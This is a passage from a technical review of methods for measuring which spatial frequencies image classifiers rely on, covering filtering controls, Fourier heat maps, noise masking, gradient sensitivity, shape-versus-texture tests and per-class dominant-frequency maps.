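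Mild filters may be less of a problem. Wolff and colleagues found that blurring images made models' mistakes more like people's. If the blur had mainly pushed the models into default answers, their new mistakes should have had little to do with which images people find hard. So it is reasonable to take the effect of a mild blur more or less at face value, but this finding doesn't justify doing the same for high-pass filters or harsh cut-offs.

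Finally, failure under a harmless filter matters whatever the cause. A classifier that loses 18 points on slightly blurred pictures will do badly with a camera that is slightly out of focus, whether the blur removed evidence or the threshold was badly placed. Claims about robustness therefore don't need step 2. Jo and Bengio's narrower conclusion, that networks are tuned to the image statistics of their training set, doesn't need it either, because it predicts a drop when those statistics change. The drop gives less support to their wider hypothesis, that networks do not learn abstract concepts, because the brittle classifier uses the right feature and still fails.

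### Controls that would help

Hooker and colleagues' random ranking can be adapted to frequencies. One deletes the same number of coefficients as the filter, but chooses them at random, deleting mirror pairs together, and compares the two accuracy drops. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the same comparison for pixels, measuring the drop relative to random deletion. Jo and Bengio's random mask can't be used for this comparison because it deletes about 10% of the coefficients, while their low-pass mask on CIFAR-10 deletes 63%.

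Two masks that delete the same number of coefficients can remove very different amounts of energy. Under the inverse-square law, the low-pass mask that deletes 63% of the coefficients removes only about 15% of a picture's energy, whereas deleting 63% at random would remove about 63% on average. A low-pass filter could therefore look harmless beside a random control simply because it changes the picture much less.

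Energy-matched removal corrects for this by deleting the same amount of energy from another band, but the number of coefficients deleted then differs greatly. On a 32-pixel picture, the 583 coefficients outside radius 12 hold about as much energy as four near the centre, one mirror pair at one cycle per image and another at two. Running both controls makes sense because neither matches the filter in every respect. If deleting band B lowers accuracy more than either control does, the size of the change probably doesn't explain the drop, though the band's absence could still upset a threshold.

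It also helps to record the answers as well as the accuracy. Jain and colleagues and the 2017 comparison with people both used entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where p_c is the share of pictures to which the network gives label c. With 16 categories, entropy is 4 bits if the network uses all of them equally and 0 if it always gives the same answer. A sharp fall in entropy is a warning that the network has dropped into a default.

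The most informative control is to replace a frequency band instead of deleting it. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) did this with artificial data, replacing each deleted value with a new sample from the distribution that had generated it, so the altered data still resembled the data the model was trained on. The exact distribution of photographs is unknown, but the replacement band can come from another photograph. The band then has a strength typical of photographs, the image keeps roughly its usual contrast, and only the band's content is wrong.

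In the swapped rows for the toy classifiers, each picture receives a frequency band from a picture of the other class, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches the label of the picture that received the band.

| Test | Brittle classifier | Redundant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 100% | 100% |
| High band deleted | 50% | 100% |
| Low band deleted | 50% | 100% |
| High band deleted, classifier retrained | 100% | 100% |
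| Low band deleted, classifier retrained | 50% | 100% |
| High band swapped | 100% | 50% |
| Low band swapped | 0% | 50% |

Only swapping bands between pictures correctly shows which bands each classifier uses. The brittle classifier's answer never changes when the high band is swapped, and it always matches the class that a swapped low band came from. The redundant classifier, which lost no accuracy in any deletion test, misclassifies half the pictures whichever band is swapped, because a band of 2 from class 1 is enough to make it label a class 0 picture "class 1".

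Several groups have made hybrids like those Lin and colleagues used for training. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) describes 1,200 hybrids in 16 categories, each combining the lowest 30% of frequencies from one greyscale ImageNet picture with the other 70% from a picture of a different category. *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (2022) used 63,000 hybrids of ten kinds of fruit. People see the finely detailed fruit up close and the blurred one from a distance, and the models' answers broadly matched what people see.

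*Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* compared a network's internal responses to hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. After full training, the responses differed when the high frequencies differed, but were similar when only the low frequencies did. This is better evidence of a preference for fine detail than an accuracy drop under a low-pass filter, because the hybrids contained both low and high frequencies. A network trained with a mixed regime was sensitive to both.

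Hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, are also somewhat unnatural. The coarse and fine parts of an edge line up in a photograph but not in a hybrid, and this mismatch alone might lower a network's accuracy. Swapping bands between two pictures of the same class tests for this. If accuracy falls about as much as it does when the bands come from different classes, the mismatch is the cause. If it falls much less, the network was responding to the content of the band from the other class.

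## Other ways to measure which frequencies a model depends on

Instead of deleting a frequency band or swapping it between pictures, researchers can add a disturbance of known strength at one frequency, or calculate how a tiny change to an unaltered picture would affect the network's error. Papers often present the results as the frequencies a network "relies on" or is "biased" towards. But the tests measure different quantities, and some give the network pictures at least as strange as filtered ones.

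### Adding one wave at a time

The Fourier heat map, which Yin and colleagues introduced in its present form, shows how much error a single added wave causes. For each position (i, j) in the grid of frequencies, they make an image U that contains only that wave, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. They add it to a test picture X at a fixed strength v:

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},\qquad r\in\{-1,1\}$$

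The sign r is random, and each colour channel gets its own wave. They run the trained network on many pictures altered this way, record the error rate, and repeat for every frequency. They then colour the grid by error rate to make the map. They used v = 4 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and v = 15.7 on the whole ImageNet validation set. If v applies to each channel separately, a typical pixel changes by about 0.13 in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1.

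Perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies caused an ordinary network to make many errors on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training with random noise made networks far more robust to high-frequency perturbations and slightly less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. Adding certain single waves to ImageNet images raised the error above 90%, although the objects remained recognisable.

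The heat map test leaves the image's own content in place, so no frequency band is empty. But the added wave is very unnatural, especially at high frequencies. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image follows the inverse-square law and its pixels have a standard deviation of 0.2. A wave of strength 4 then has about four times the energy the image normally has in a wave of one cycle per image, but nearly 600 times what it has in a wave of 12 cycles. The added wave also has about three times the energy of all the image's content above radius 12. High error at high frequencies therefore shows that a very strong fine pattern disrupts the network's predictions, but not that the network normally relies on fine detail.

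The heat map also doesn't reliably predict how well a network will handle image corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as the fog in CIFAR-10-C. The heat map improved at low frequencies, where fog has most of its energy, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. A corruption's effect on accuracy evidently depends on more than its spectrum.

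*FastDINOv2* (2025) applies the method to image encoders trained with a frequency-based curriculum. It finds that they have lower errors than standard DINOv2 over much of the map but are more susceptible between the middle and high frequencies.

### Masking a band with noise

Critical-band masking comes from research on hearing and vision. An experimenter adds noise to one band and finds how much of it a person can tolerate before recognition fails. If a little noise is enough, the person presumably needed that band. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used the method to compare 14 people with 76 networks:

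1. They converted 1,100 ImageNet pictures to grey and cut the contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white.
2. They added noise in one of seven bands, each an octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16.
3. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories.
4. For each band, the researchers found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%, and converted it to a sensitivity score from 0 to 4.
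5. They fitted a bell curve to the seven scores.

They call the fitted curve the observer's channel:

$$f(x)=A\exp\left[-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right],\qquad \text{bandwidth}=2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

Here x is measured in octaves, μ is the centre of the channel, A is its height and σ is its spread. The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height. People had a bandwidth of 1.00 octave, with sensitivity typically peaking at 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at many low and high frequencies therefore disrupts networks but not people.

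The human figure is less precise than it looks because the fit depends on only one or two bands. The bands are an octave apart, and a bell curve one octave wide falls to a sixteenth of its height one octave from the peak. Bands in which people withstood even the strongest noise scored zero, though stronger noise might have revealed some sensitivity. The gap between people and networks is large enough that some error of this kind would not eliminate it.

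The noise matches natural pictures better than a heat map's waves do. Under the inverse-square law, every octave holds about the same energy, so noise of a given strength has the same ratio to the picture's own content in every band. But if the original pixels have a standard deviation of 0.2, even the weakest noise is slightly stronger than that content, and the strongest is about ten times as strong. Networks can fail on noise they weren't trained on even when the picture contains ample information, so masking also has the off-distribution problem.

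The images' low contrast may also account for part of the 5.98-octave channel width. Gavrikov and Keuper note in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) that adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images even before noise is added. A network whose accuracy starts closer to 50% needs less noise in every band to fall below that level, which makes its channel look wider.

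The human result is also hard to reconcile with the blurring experiments of Wolff and colleagues. Their best blur removes most of the detail from 28 cycles per image upwards, yet it made models' mistakes more like people's. If people depended mainly on the band from 28 to 56 cycles, removing it should have made the models less like them. Viewing time may explain the difference, since people saw each picture only briefly in Wolff and colleagues' data but had unlimited time in the masking study. Noise and filtering may also test different things, and Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods give different results in people.

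*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies band-limited noise to images given to InternVL 3, a model that handles both images and text. The noise changed the pixels by the same average amount in every band. In both the 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions, accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies where the model's contrast sensitivity peaked.

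### Removing bands of comparable size

Abello and co-authors (2021) kept the deletion method but tried to make the deletions comparable. They divided the spectrum into non-overlapping diamond-shaped rings, which they call "discs", with an equal share of "energy" in each. They used five discs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for a nine-class version of ImageNet and for the face dataset VGGFace2. They removed one disc at a time, always keeping the average brightness, and measured its importance by the fall in accuracy. They also divided that fall by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change in a pixel.

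The third and fourth discs from the centre mattered most on CIFAR-10, and the second and third mattered most on SVHN. On ImageNet and VGGFace2, with images 160 pixels wide, removing the lower-frequency discs generally caused larger falls in accuracy. When these falls were divided by MSE, middle to high frequencies had the largest effect on every dataset. The researchers therefore suggest that "mid-frequency" bias would be a better name than high-frequency bias. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks lost different amounts of accuracy, but the pattern across discs was nearly the same.

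Their definition of energy affects these results. They use the magnitude of each coefficient, whereas MSE depends on the magnitude squared. If the discs held equal shares of squared magnitude, removing any of them would cause the same MSE, and dividing accuracy loss by MSE would not change their ranking. Because the discs hold equal shares of plain magnitude instead, the outer ones hold much less squared magnitude. On ImageNet and VGGFace2, MSE fell much faster than accuracy loss from one disc to the next, so the higher discs had a greater accuracy loss per unit of MSE.

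The method does nothing about the off-distribution problem beyond limiting differences in the size of the deletion, and it still misses redundant bands.

Measuring changes in output probabilities as well as accuracy can help reveal a model's use of redundant frequency bands. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) removes seven octave-wide bands in turn and measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's output probabilities before and after. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart, so it can detect a loss of confidence even when the answer doesn't change. Deleting either band halves the last section's redundant classifier's score for class 1 from 4 to 2, so the divergence would show that the classifier uses both bands.

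*Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) handles redundancy with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are frequency bands. A band's credit is the gain from adding it, averaged over every order in which the bands could be added. With a low band L and a high band H, the credit of the low band is

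$$\phi_L=\tfrac12\big[v(L)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(L,H)-v(H)\big]$$

where v is the score with only the listed bands present. The paper uses a measure of information for v, but accuracy is easier to follow. The redundant classifier scores 100% with either band or both, and 50% with neither, so each band earns 25 points, which is fair.

The high band is useless for telling the classes apart, but the brittle classifier scores 100% with both bands and 50% when either or both are missing. The rule therefore also gives each of its bands 25 points. This divides credit sensibly, but the rule still depends on scores from images with missing bands.

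### Calculating sensitivity from gradients

Krishnamachari and colleagues avoid altering the picture at all. Their Fourier sensitivity starts from the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the network's error would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. They average the gradient over the three colour channels and take its Fourier transform. Since the transform preserves lengths and angles, the result is also the gradient with respect to the picture's Fourier coefficients. If F(u, v) is the transformed gradient and r(u, v) the distance from the centre of the grid, rounded to a whole number, the share of sensitivity at radius k is

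$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

They average these shares over 1,000 validation pictures.

Ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially those in the middle. CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies and SVHN networks to low ones. After adversarial training, networks on all three datasets were most sensitive to low frequencies. Tests with single-wave noise gave similar results for ordinary networks. Errors were highest with medium to high frequency waves on CIFAR-10 and with low to medium frequency waves on SVHN.

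There is some evidence that the gradient spectrum reflects which frequencies a network uses. Krishnamachari and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 pictures into four squares and shuffled them, which destroys an object's overall layout but keeps much of its detail. An ordinary network still scored 66.5%, while one trained with a penalty on sensitivity to middle and high frequencies scored 43.2%, as expected if it depended more on layout.

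Because the pictures are unaltered, the gradient largely escapes the off-distribution problem. It has limits of its own:

- P_k adds up a whole ring, and outer rings contain more coefficients. A network equally sensitive to every coefficient would have a P_16 about four times its P_4.
- Dividing by the total gives every picture equal weight, including those where the network is so certain that its gradient is almost zero.
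- The gradient describes only tiny changes. A network may respond quite differently when a band disappears.

The gradient also can't distinguish frequencies that help the classifier identify the image from frequencies that only change its score, because the brittle classifier's score has the same gradient in its useful low band and its useless high band.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, use a related measure, the spectrum of the adversarial changes that fool a network. These changes follow the gradient and closely match its frequency profile. The researchers studied networks trained to have internal responses like human brain activity, which makes them more resistant to attack. They asked whether this resistance came from relying more on low frequencies, or on the 28-to-56-cycle band where Subramanian and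 colleagues had found the human channel.

Across seven brain-guided networks and three controls, each compared with an unguided baseline, robustness rose with the share of adversarial energy in the human channel. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means that two orderings agree exactly. For frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, it was 0.87.

They then tried to produce the benefit directly. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the positions of the waves outside a chosen frequency band. This disrupted the content of the other frequencies without removing them, which avoids one of the main faults of ordinary filtering. Steering networks towards the human channel did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Steering them towards low frequencies helped modestly, even though it shifted their frequency profiles much further than brain guidance had. The correlation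 of 0.98 therefore seems to reflect a by-product of brain guidance. The experiment gives little support to Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that networks with narrower channels might be more robust.

### Why the rankings can disagree

Even without any off-distribution effects, these methods can rank the bands of one network in opposite orders. Take a classifier that multiplies the strength of each of three bands by a weight and adds the products to get a score. As in photographs, the low band is the strongest:

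| | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural strength | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight in the classifier | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient (change in score per tiny unit) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Change from added noise of strength 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Change when the band is deleted | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Change on deletion, divided by squared strength | 0.06 | 0.75 | 6 |

The gradient and fixed-strength noise depend only on the weights, so they rank the high band first. Deletion multiplies each weight by the strength of its band, which ranks the low band first. Dividing the deletion result by MSE, which here amounts to the squared strength, reverses the order again. This division would favour weak bands even if all three weights were equal, so it may explain some of the advantage that Abello and co-authors found for higher frequencies.

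That fits the ImageNet results, where gradients peak in the middle of the spectrum but deleting low frequencies reduces accuracy most. The experiments used different ImageNet networks and picture sizes, so other causes may contribute to the difference. Gradients should agree more often with noise tests, as they do on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but strong noise can change the input far beyond the range in which the gradient predicts the network's response well.

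None of the rows in the table shows whether a band varies with the class, but hybrid pictures help show this. Li and colleagues derived a single score from hybrids by moving the frequency at which the two pictures join until the network was equally likely to name either. They call this point the reversal frequency. When it is low, the network tends to name the low-frequency picture even if that picture supplies only a narrow range of frequencies.

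An ordinary network trained on grey CIFAR-10 pictures had a reversal frequency of 0.528, in the paper's normalised units, and one trained to resemble mouse visual cortex had 0.371. The mouse-like network's adversarial changes were also lower in frequency, with half their energy below 0.316, compared with 0.442 for the ordinary network. The two measures agreed less well for a network trained with monkey data. Its reversal frequency was clearly lower than that of the ordinary network it was compared with (0.376 against 0.426), but the frequency below which half the energy of its adversarial changes lay was almost the same (0.306 against 0.316, well within the spread between pictures).

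### Suppressing texture or shape

Some researchers measure reliance on texture and shape instead of frequency bands. Texture is mostly fine detail, but sharp outlines also contain high frequencies, so dividing images into texture and shape doesn't exactly match dividing them by frequency. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on images whose textures gave no clue to the class. When shape and texture conflicted, it classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary ResNet-50. But it kept 56% of its accuracy on low-pass images, while the ordinary network kept 63%.

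Those conflict tests come from a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and others, which concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that in these tests the "texture" of an object often included parts of its shape and also filled the background, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have made them favour shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more pictures in which the supposed texture contains recognisable structure.

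Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one kind of feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. To suppress texture they use a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. Fine patterns fade, but strong edges survive better than under a Gaussian blur. (Its settings were a width of 12 pixels, a colour spread of 170 and a spatial spread of 75.) To disrupt shape they cut the picture into a grid and shuffle the squares, with a 3-by-3 grid for global shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

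| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shapes in the images were broken up than when textures were smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, networks for satellite and aerial pictures lost much more accuracy from texture smoothing than networks for everyday photographs did.

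Comparing the columns directly is fair only if the alterations are equally severe, and Burgert and colleagues' checks suggest that they aren't. By their measures, with almost the same settings, the bilateral filter left 52% of the pictures' texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. The shuffle also creates artificial edges between squares, which the researchers accept may affect the networks. The human results in the table partly control for severity. The ResNet-50 lost about three times as much accuracy as people did when local shape was disrupted, but about ten times as much when texture was suppressed.

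Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both alterations on one scale. They describe each picture by a fixed set of wavelet features (measurements of detail at several scales and positions) and find the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered pictures. Let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an alteration is then

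$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

They compared Gaussian blur with a smooth warping of the picture, used in place of the shuffle, at many strengths. At similar values of this index, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues and suggests that the CNNs rely more on texture.

The index has a weakness similar to the one it is meant to correct. Jiang and colleagues fitted their categories to 800 unaltered pictures, using up to 512 dimensions, and measured the baseline separation between them on the same pictures. With so many dimensions and so few pictures, part of that separation must come from chance patterns in the sample. An alteration could lower the index just by disturbing those patterns, without removing anything that identifies the object. Jiang and colleagues also changed both the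 shape test and the scale, so it is hard to tell which change caused the reversal. Retraining networks on blurred and on warped pictures would give a more direct estimate of how much information each alteration leaves. For now, the claim that CNNs rely mainly on shape looks no more secure than the claim that they rely mainly on texture.

### Whether the scores predict generalisation

If a score captured something important about how a network recognizes images, it might predict how well the network handles new kinds of picture. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on their 48 ResNet-50 networks, using the low-pass and high-pass scores described earlier and a modified version of critical-band masking. They used all 50,000 validation pictures and all 1,000 categories, and measured accuracy relative to each network's score on low-contrast pictures without noise, so that networks weak on low contrast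 weren't penalized for it.

The table gives the rank correlation of each score with accuracy on four groups of tests. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or difficult pictures | Drawings and other renditions | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| High-pass | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
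| Channel bandwidth | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| Channel centre | – | – | – | – |
| Peak noise sensitivity | 0.30 | – | – | −0.43 |

(One passage of the paper describes the bandwidth correlations with the opposite signs. Its chart of correlations and its closing discussion agree with the signs here.)

No score predicts success on all four kinds of test. Networks with narrower channels did better on everything except adversarial attacks. Networks with wider channels were more robust to those attacks, as Subramanian and colleagues had found among adversarially trained networks. The centre of the channel did not predict success on any of the tests. Peak noise sensitivity values clustered so close to the maximum that Gavrikov and Keuper doubt whether the score measures anything useful in a study like theirs.

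The low-pass score has no overall correlation with accuracy on corrupted images because the correlations within two groups of networks cancel out. The correlation is −0.91 among adversarially trained networks and 0.48 among the rest, so studying each group alone would lead to opposite conclusions about whether low frequencies make a network robust.

The high-pass score comes closest to a general predictor, but even the network with the highest score recognised only about 9% of high-pass pictures on average. Accuracy on the other tests rose as networks began to recognise a few high-pass pictures, then levelled off or fell. Gavrikov and Keuper worry that the benefit may come from frequency shortcuts in the datasets, but they think it unlikely that so many different test sets would all contain the same shortcuts.

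## Dominant-frequency maps for individual classes

A score averaged over many classes can hide a shortcut that affects only one of them, so Shunxin Wang and colleagues at the University of Twente examined classes one at a time in their 2023 study. They argue that a network learns whatever separates the classes most easily. If a few frequencies do that for some class, the network may learn little else about it. They first used artificial images, where they could choose the frequencies in each class, and then used photographs.

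### Four artificial datasets

Wang and colleagues divided the spectrum of a 32-by-32-pixel picture into four bands, from B1 (the lowest) to B4 (the highest), and made four datasets with four classes each. To make a picture, they drew at least eight frequencies at random from the bands allowed for its class. The chance of drawing a frequency at radius r was proportional to 1/(r + 1), so low frequencies came up more often, roughly as in photographs. Each dataset singles out one band, b:

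| Class | Bands it may contain | Planted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | all except b | yes |
| C1 | all except b | no |
| C2 | all four | no |
| C3 | only b | no |

The planted pattern consists of eight diagonal waves, which the researchers removed from the other three classes. Nothing else distinguishes C0 from C1.

They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and followed its F₁-score for each class over the first 500 training steps:

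$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of pictures of the class that the network labels correctly, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of other pictures it wrongly gives that label. In all four datasets, including the one where C3 contains only the highest band, C3 generally had the highest score in the first steps, followed by C0. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues report in *Supplementary material* that AlexNet, ResNet-9 and VGG-16 also learned C3 first.

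So networks don't always learn low frequencies first. It is less clear whether they can learn high frequencies first, because a picture made only from B4 also has nothing in B1, B2 or B3, unlike the other pictures in its dataset. A network could recognise C3 by this missing low-frequency content, and would then still have learned about low frequencies first.

The researchers then tested the trained networks on pictures that kept only two of the four bands. C2 normally contains all four, so they reasoned that a network that still recognises it from two is probably using a shortcut. Keeping only B1 and B4 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on C2 by one percentage point in the dataset with b = B1 and raised it by one point in the dataset with b = B4. In the other two datasets, with other pairs of bands, accuracy fell by 9 and 18 points.

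The one-point rise on C2 is weak evidence that the network could recognise the class from two bands, because it also gave the label C2 to many pictures from other classes. Wang and colleagues' chart of the errors shows that, on the same filtered pictures, accuracy on C1 fell by 47 points and the share of C1 pictures labelled C2 rose by 39 points. The wrong label also depended on the network, with VGG-16 mislabelling C1 pictures mostly as C2 and ResNet-9 mislabelling them as C0.

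The result for C0 is clearer. ResNet-18 lost less than two points of accuracy on this class in every dataset, although the filter removed half of the planted waves, so half of the pattern is enough to identify the class. Wang and colleagues also call this a shortcut, but the term doesn't fit well because the pattern is the only difference between C0 and C1, and the network had nothing deeper to learn.

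### Comparing the spectra of real classes

For photographs they used ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with airliners, wagons, hummingbirds, Siamese cats, oxen, golden retrievers, tailed frogs, zebras, container ships and trailer trucks. To find classes with an unusual spectrum, they devised the Accumulative Difference of Class-wise average Spectrum (ADCS). It starts from the average size of the Fourier coefficient at frequency (u, v) over all the pictures X^i of class c_i:

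$$E_{c_i}(u,v)=\frac{1}{|X^i|}\sum_{x\in X^i}\left|\mathcal{F}_x(u,v)\right|$$

The class then gains a point for every other class with a smaller average at that frequency and loses a point for every class with a larger one:

$$\text{ADCS}^{c_i}(u,v)=\sum_{c_j\ne c_i}\operatorname{sign}\big(E_{c_i}(u,v)-E_{c_j}(u,v)\big)$$

With ten classes the score runs from −9 to 9. Zebras scored high over the middle and high frequencies, presumably because of their stripes. Hummingbirds scored low across nearly the whole spectrum. (One sentence in the appendix describes hummingbirds as having high energy at many high frequencies, which contradicts the main text.)

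The measure ranks the classes but doesn't record how much they differ. If no two averages are equal, the ten classes receive the scores 9, 7, 5 and so on down to −9 at each frequency in each colour channel. Each frequency therefore has a class with the maximum score, even if all ten spectra are almost identical. A large block of neighbouring frequencies with the same high score, as for zebras, is more meaningful than a single high value, but it still doesn't show how much the pictures of two classes overlap.

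Wang and colleagues tested networks on low-pass and high-pass images during the first 1,200 training steps to see whether unusual spectra speed up learning. They measured recall, the share of a class's images that a network labels correctly, and precision, the share of a network's labels for a class that are correct. ResNet-18 had unusually high precision for zebras and recall for hummingbirds, so they conclude that it learned these two classes fastest.

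Another possible explanation for the hummingbird result is that a half-trained network might label many filtered pictures "hummingbird", because filtering removes energy from every picture and low energy is what distinguishes hummingbird pictures in this dataset. This would raise recall without the network being any better at recognising hummingbirds. But it is harder to explain the results for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 this way, because Wang and colleagues report generally higher precision as well as recall for both classes. They also caution that ADCS is meant to describe a dataset, not to predict directly which class a network will learn first.

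### Making a map

ADCS describes the pictures, so the researchers needed a second method to find out which frequencies a given network uses. It works like this for one class, say zebras:

1. Delete a single frequency from all three colour channels of the zebra pictures.
2. Run the trained network on them and record how much its loss rises. The loss is the error that training minimises, and it grows when the network becomes less confident of the right answer.
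3. Put the frequency back and do the same for every other frequency.
4. Rank the frequencies by the rise in loss and keep the top 5%. The resulting mask is the zebra class's dominant-frequency map (DFM) for that network.
5. Apply the mask to every test picture, of every class.
6. Count how many zebras, and how many other pictures, the network labels "zebra".

In symbols, with x₋₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ for a picture without the frequency (u, v), the importance of that frequency for class c is

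$$s_c(u,v)=\frac{1}{|X^c|}\sum_{x\in X^c}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{-(u,v)}),c\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),c\big)\Big]$$

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 coefficients, so a top-5% map keeps about 2,500 of them. Deleting each coefficient in turn from 500 test pictures takes 25 million runs of the network. Deleting mirror pairs together halves that number. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, say that analysis this detailed takes too much computation and work with groups of coefficients instead.

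Another weakness of the ranking is that it tests each frequency with all the others present, while step 5 uses only the chosen frequencies. Two frequencies that carry the same information, like the redundant classifier's bands, can therefore both rank near the bottom even though the network needs one of them.

Like other deletion tests, the ranking also favours strong frequencies. Abello and co-authors divided by the change in the picture, but Wang and colleagues don't. Their top-1% maps consist largely of the frequencies that make horizontal and vertical lines. Photographs usually have a lot of energy at these frequencies, partly from horizons and buildings and partly from the mismatch at the picture's borders. The maps may therefore reflect photographs in general as much as any one class.

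### The counts for ResNet-18

Wang and colleagues report true and false positive rates. The true positive rates rise in steps of 0.02 and the false positive rates in steps of about 0.0022, so the test set must have 50 pictures of each class and 450 others. Converted into counts, the results for an ordinary ResNet-18 are:

| Class | Correct on unfiltered pictures (of 50) | Correct with the class's top-5% map (of 50) | Other pictures given the label (of 450) |
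|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 49 | 40 | 16 |
| Zebra | 48 | 40 | 53 |
| Container ship | 47 | 27 | 85 |
| Hummingbird | 47 | 20 | 9 |
| Tailed frog | 42 | 7 | 1 |
| Airliner | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Trailer truck | 48 | 3 | 1 |
| Ox | 46 | 1 | 14 |
| Golden retriever | 45 | 1 | 2 |
| Wagon | 40 | 0 | 0 |

They find shortcuts for zebras and container ships, using the criterion that two rates are both high. They set no numerical threshold but suggest that choosing one could automate the search. With the zebra map, the network labels 93 pictures "zebra" and is correct on 43% of them. With the container-ship map, it is correct on 24% of the pictures it labels "container ship".

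For six of the ten classes, the network recognises at most 7 of the 50 pictures after filtering with the class's own map. The frequencies ranked as dominant are therefore often far from sufficient for recognition. With the wagon map, the network labels none of the 500 pictures "wagon". Wang and colleagues give counts only for the class that each map belongs to, so the other labels the network assigns are unknown.

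### What the false positives could mean

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the network associates the retained frequencies so strongly with zebras that it outputs "zebra" when given the same frequencies from a picture of something else. But "zebra" could also be the network's default label for pictures this strange, much as some earlier networks labeled nearly every noisy picture a bottle.

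The trigger explanation has a difficulty, because the mask only removes frequencies and cannot add a zebra's stripes to a picture of a frog. The frog picture keeps whatever strength it already had at the remaining frequencies. If the network had learned that strong waves at these frequencies mean "zebra", most filtered frogs would have too little of them to be classified as zebras. The true positive rate would then be high and the false positive rate low, as with the Siamese cats in the table, and the criterion does not count that as a shortcut.

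The network mislabels 53 pictures as zebras when it has only the 5% of frequencies that the zebra map retains, but not when it also has the other 95%. This does not show that the retained frequencies are enough to produce a zebra label whatever else a picture contains, because the filtered pictures contain nothing else.

Defaulting to the label "zebra" can't alone explain the zebra result either. A network that ignored the pictures would label zebras and other pictures "zebra" at the same rate, but ResNet-18 gives that label to 80% of zebras and 12% of other pictures. The retained frequencies must therefore contain some information about the class.

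The balance is different for a ResNet-18 trained with stylised pictures (abbreviated SIN), which replace the textures of objects so that the network has to rely more on shape. With the Siamese-cat map, this network gives the label "Siamese cat" to 49 of 50 Siamese cats and 246 of the 450 other pictures. 17% of those labels are right, compared with 10% for random labelling. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shortcut based on shape. Real Siamese cats do get the label more often than other pictures, but the network probably also gives it largely by default, whatever the picture shows.

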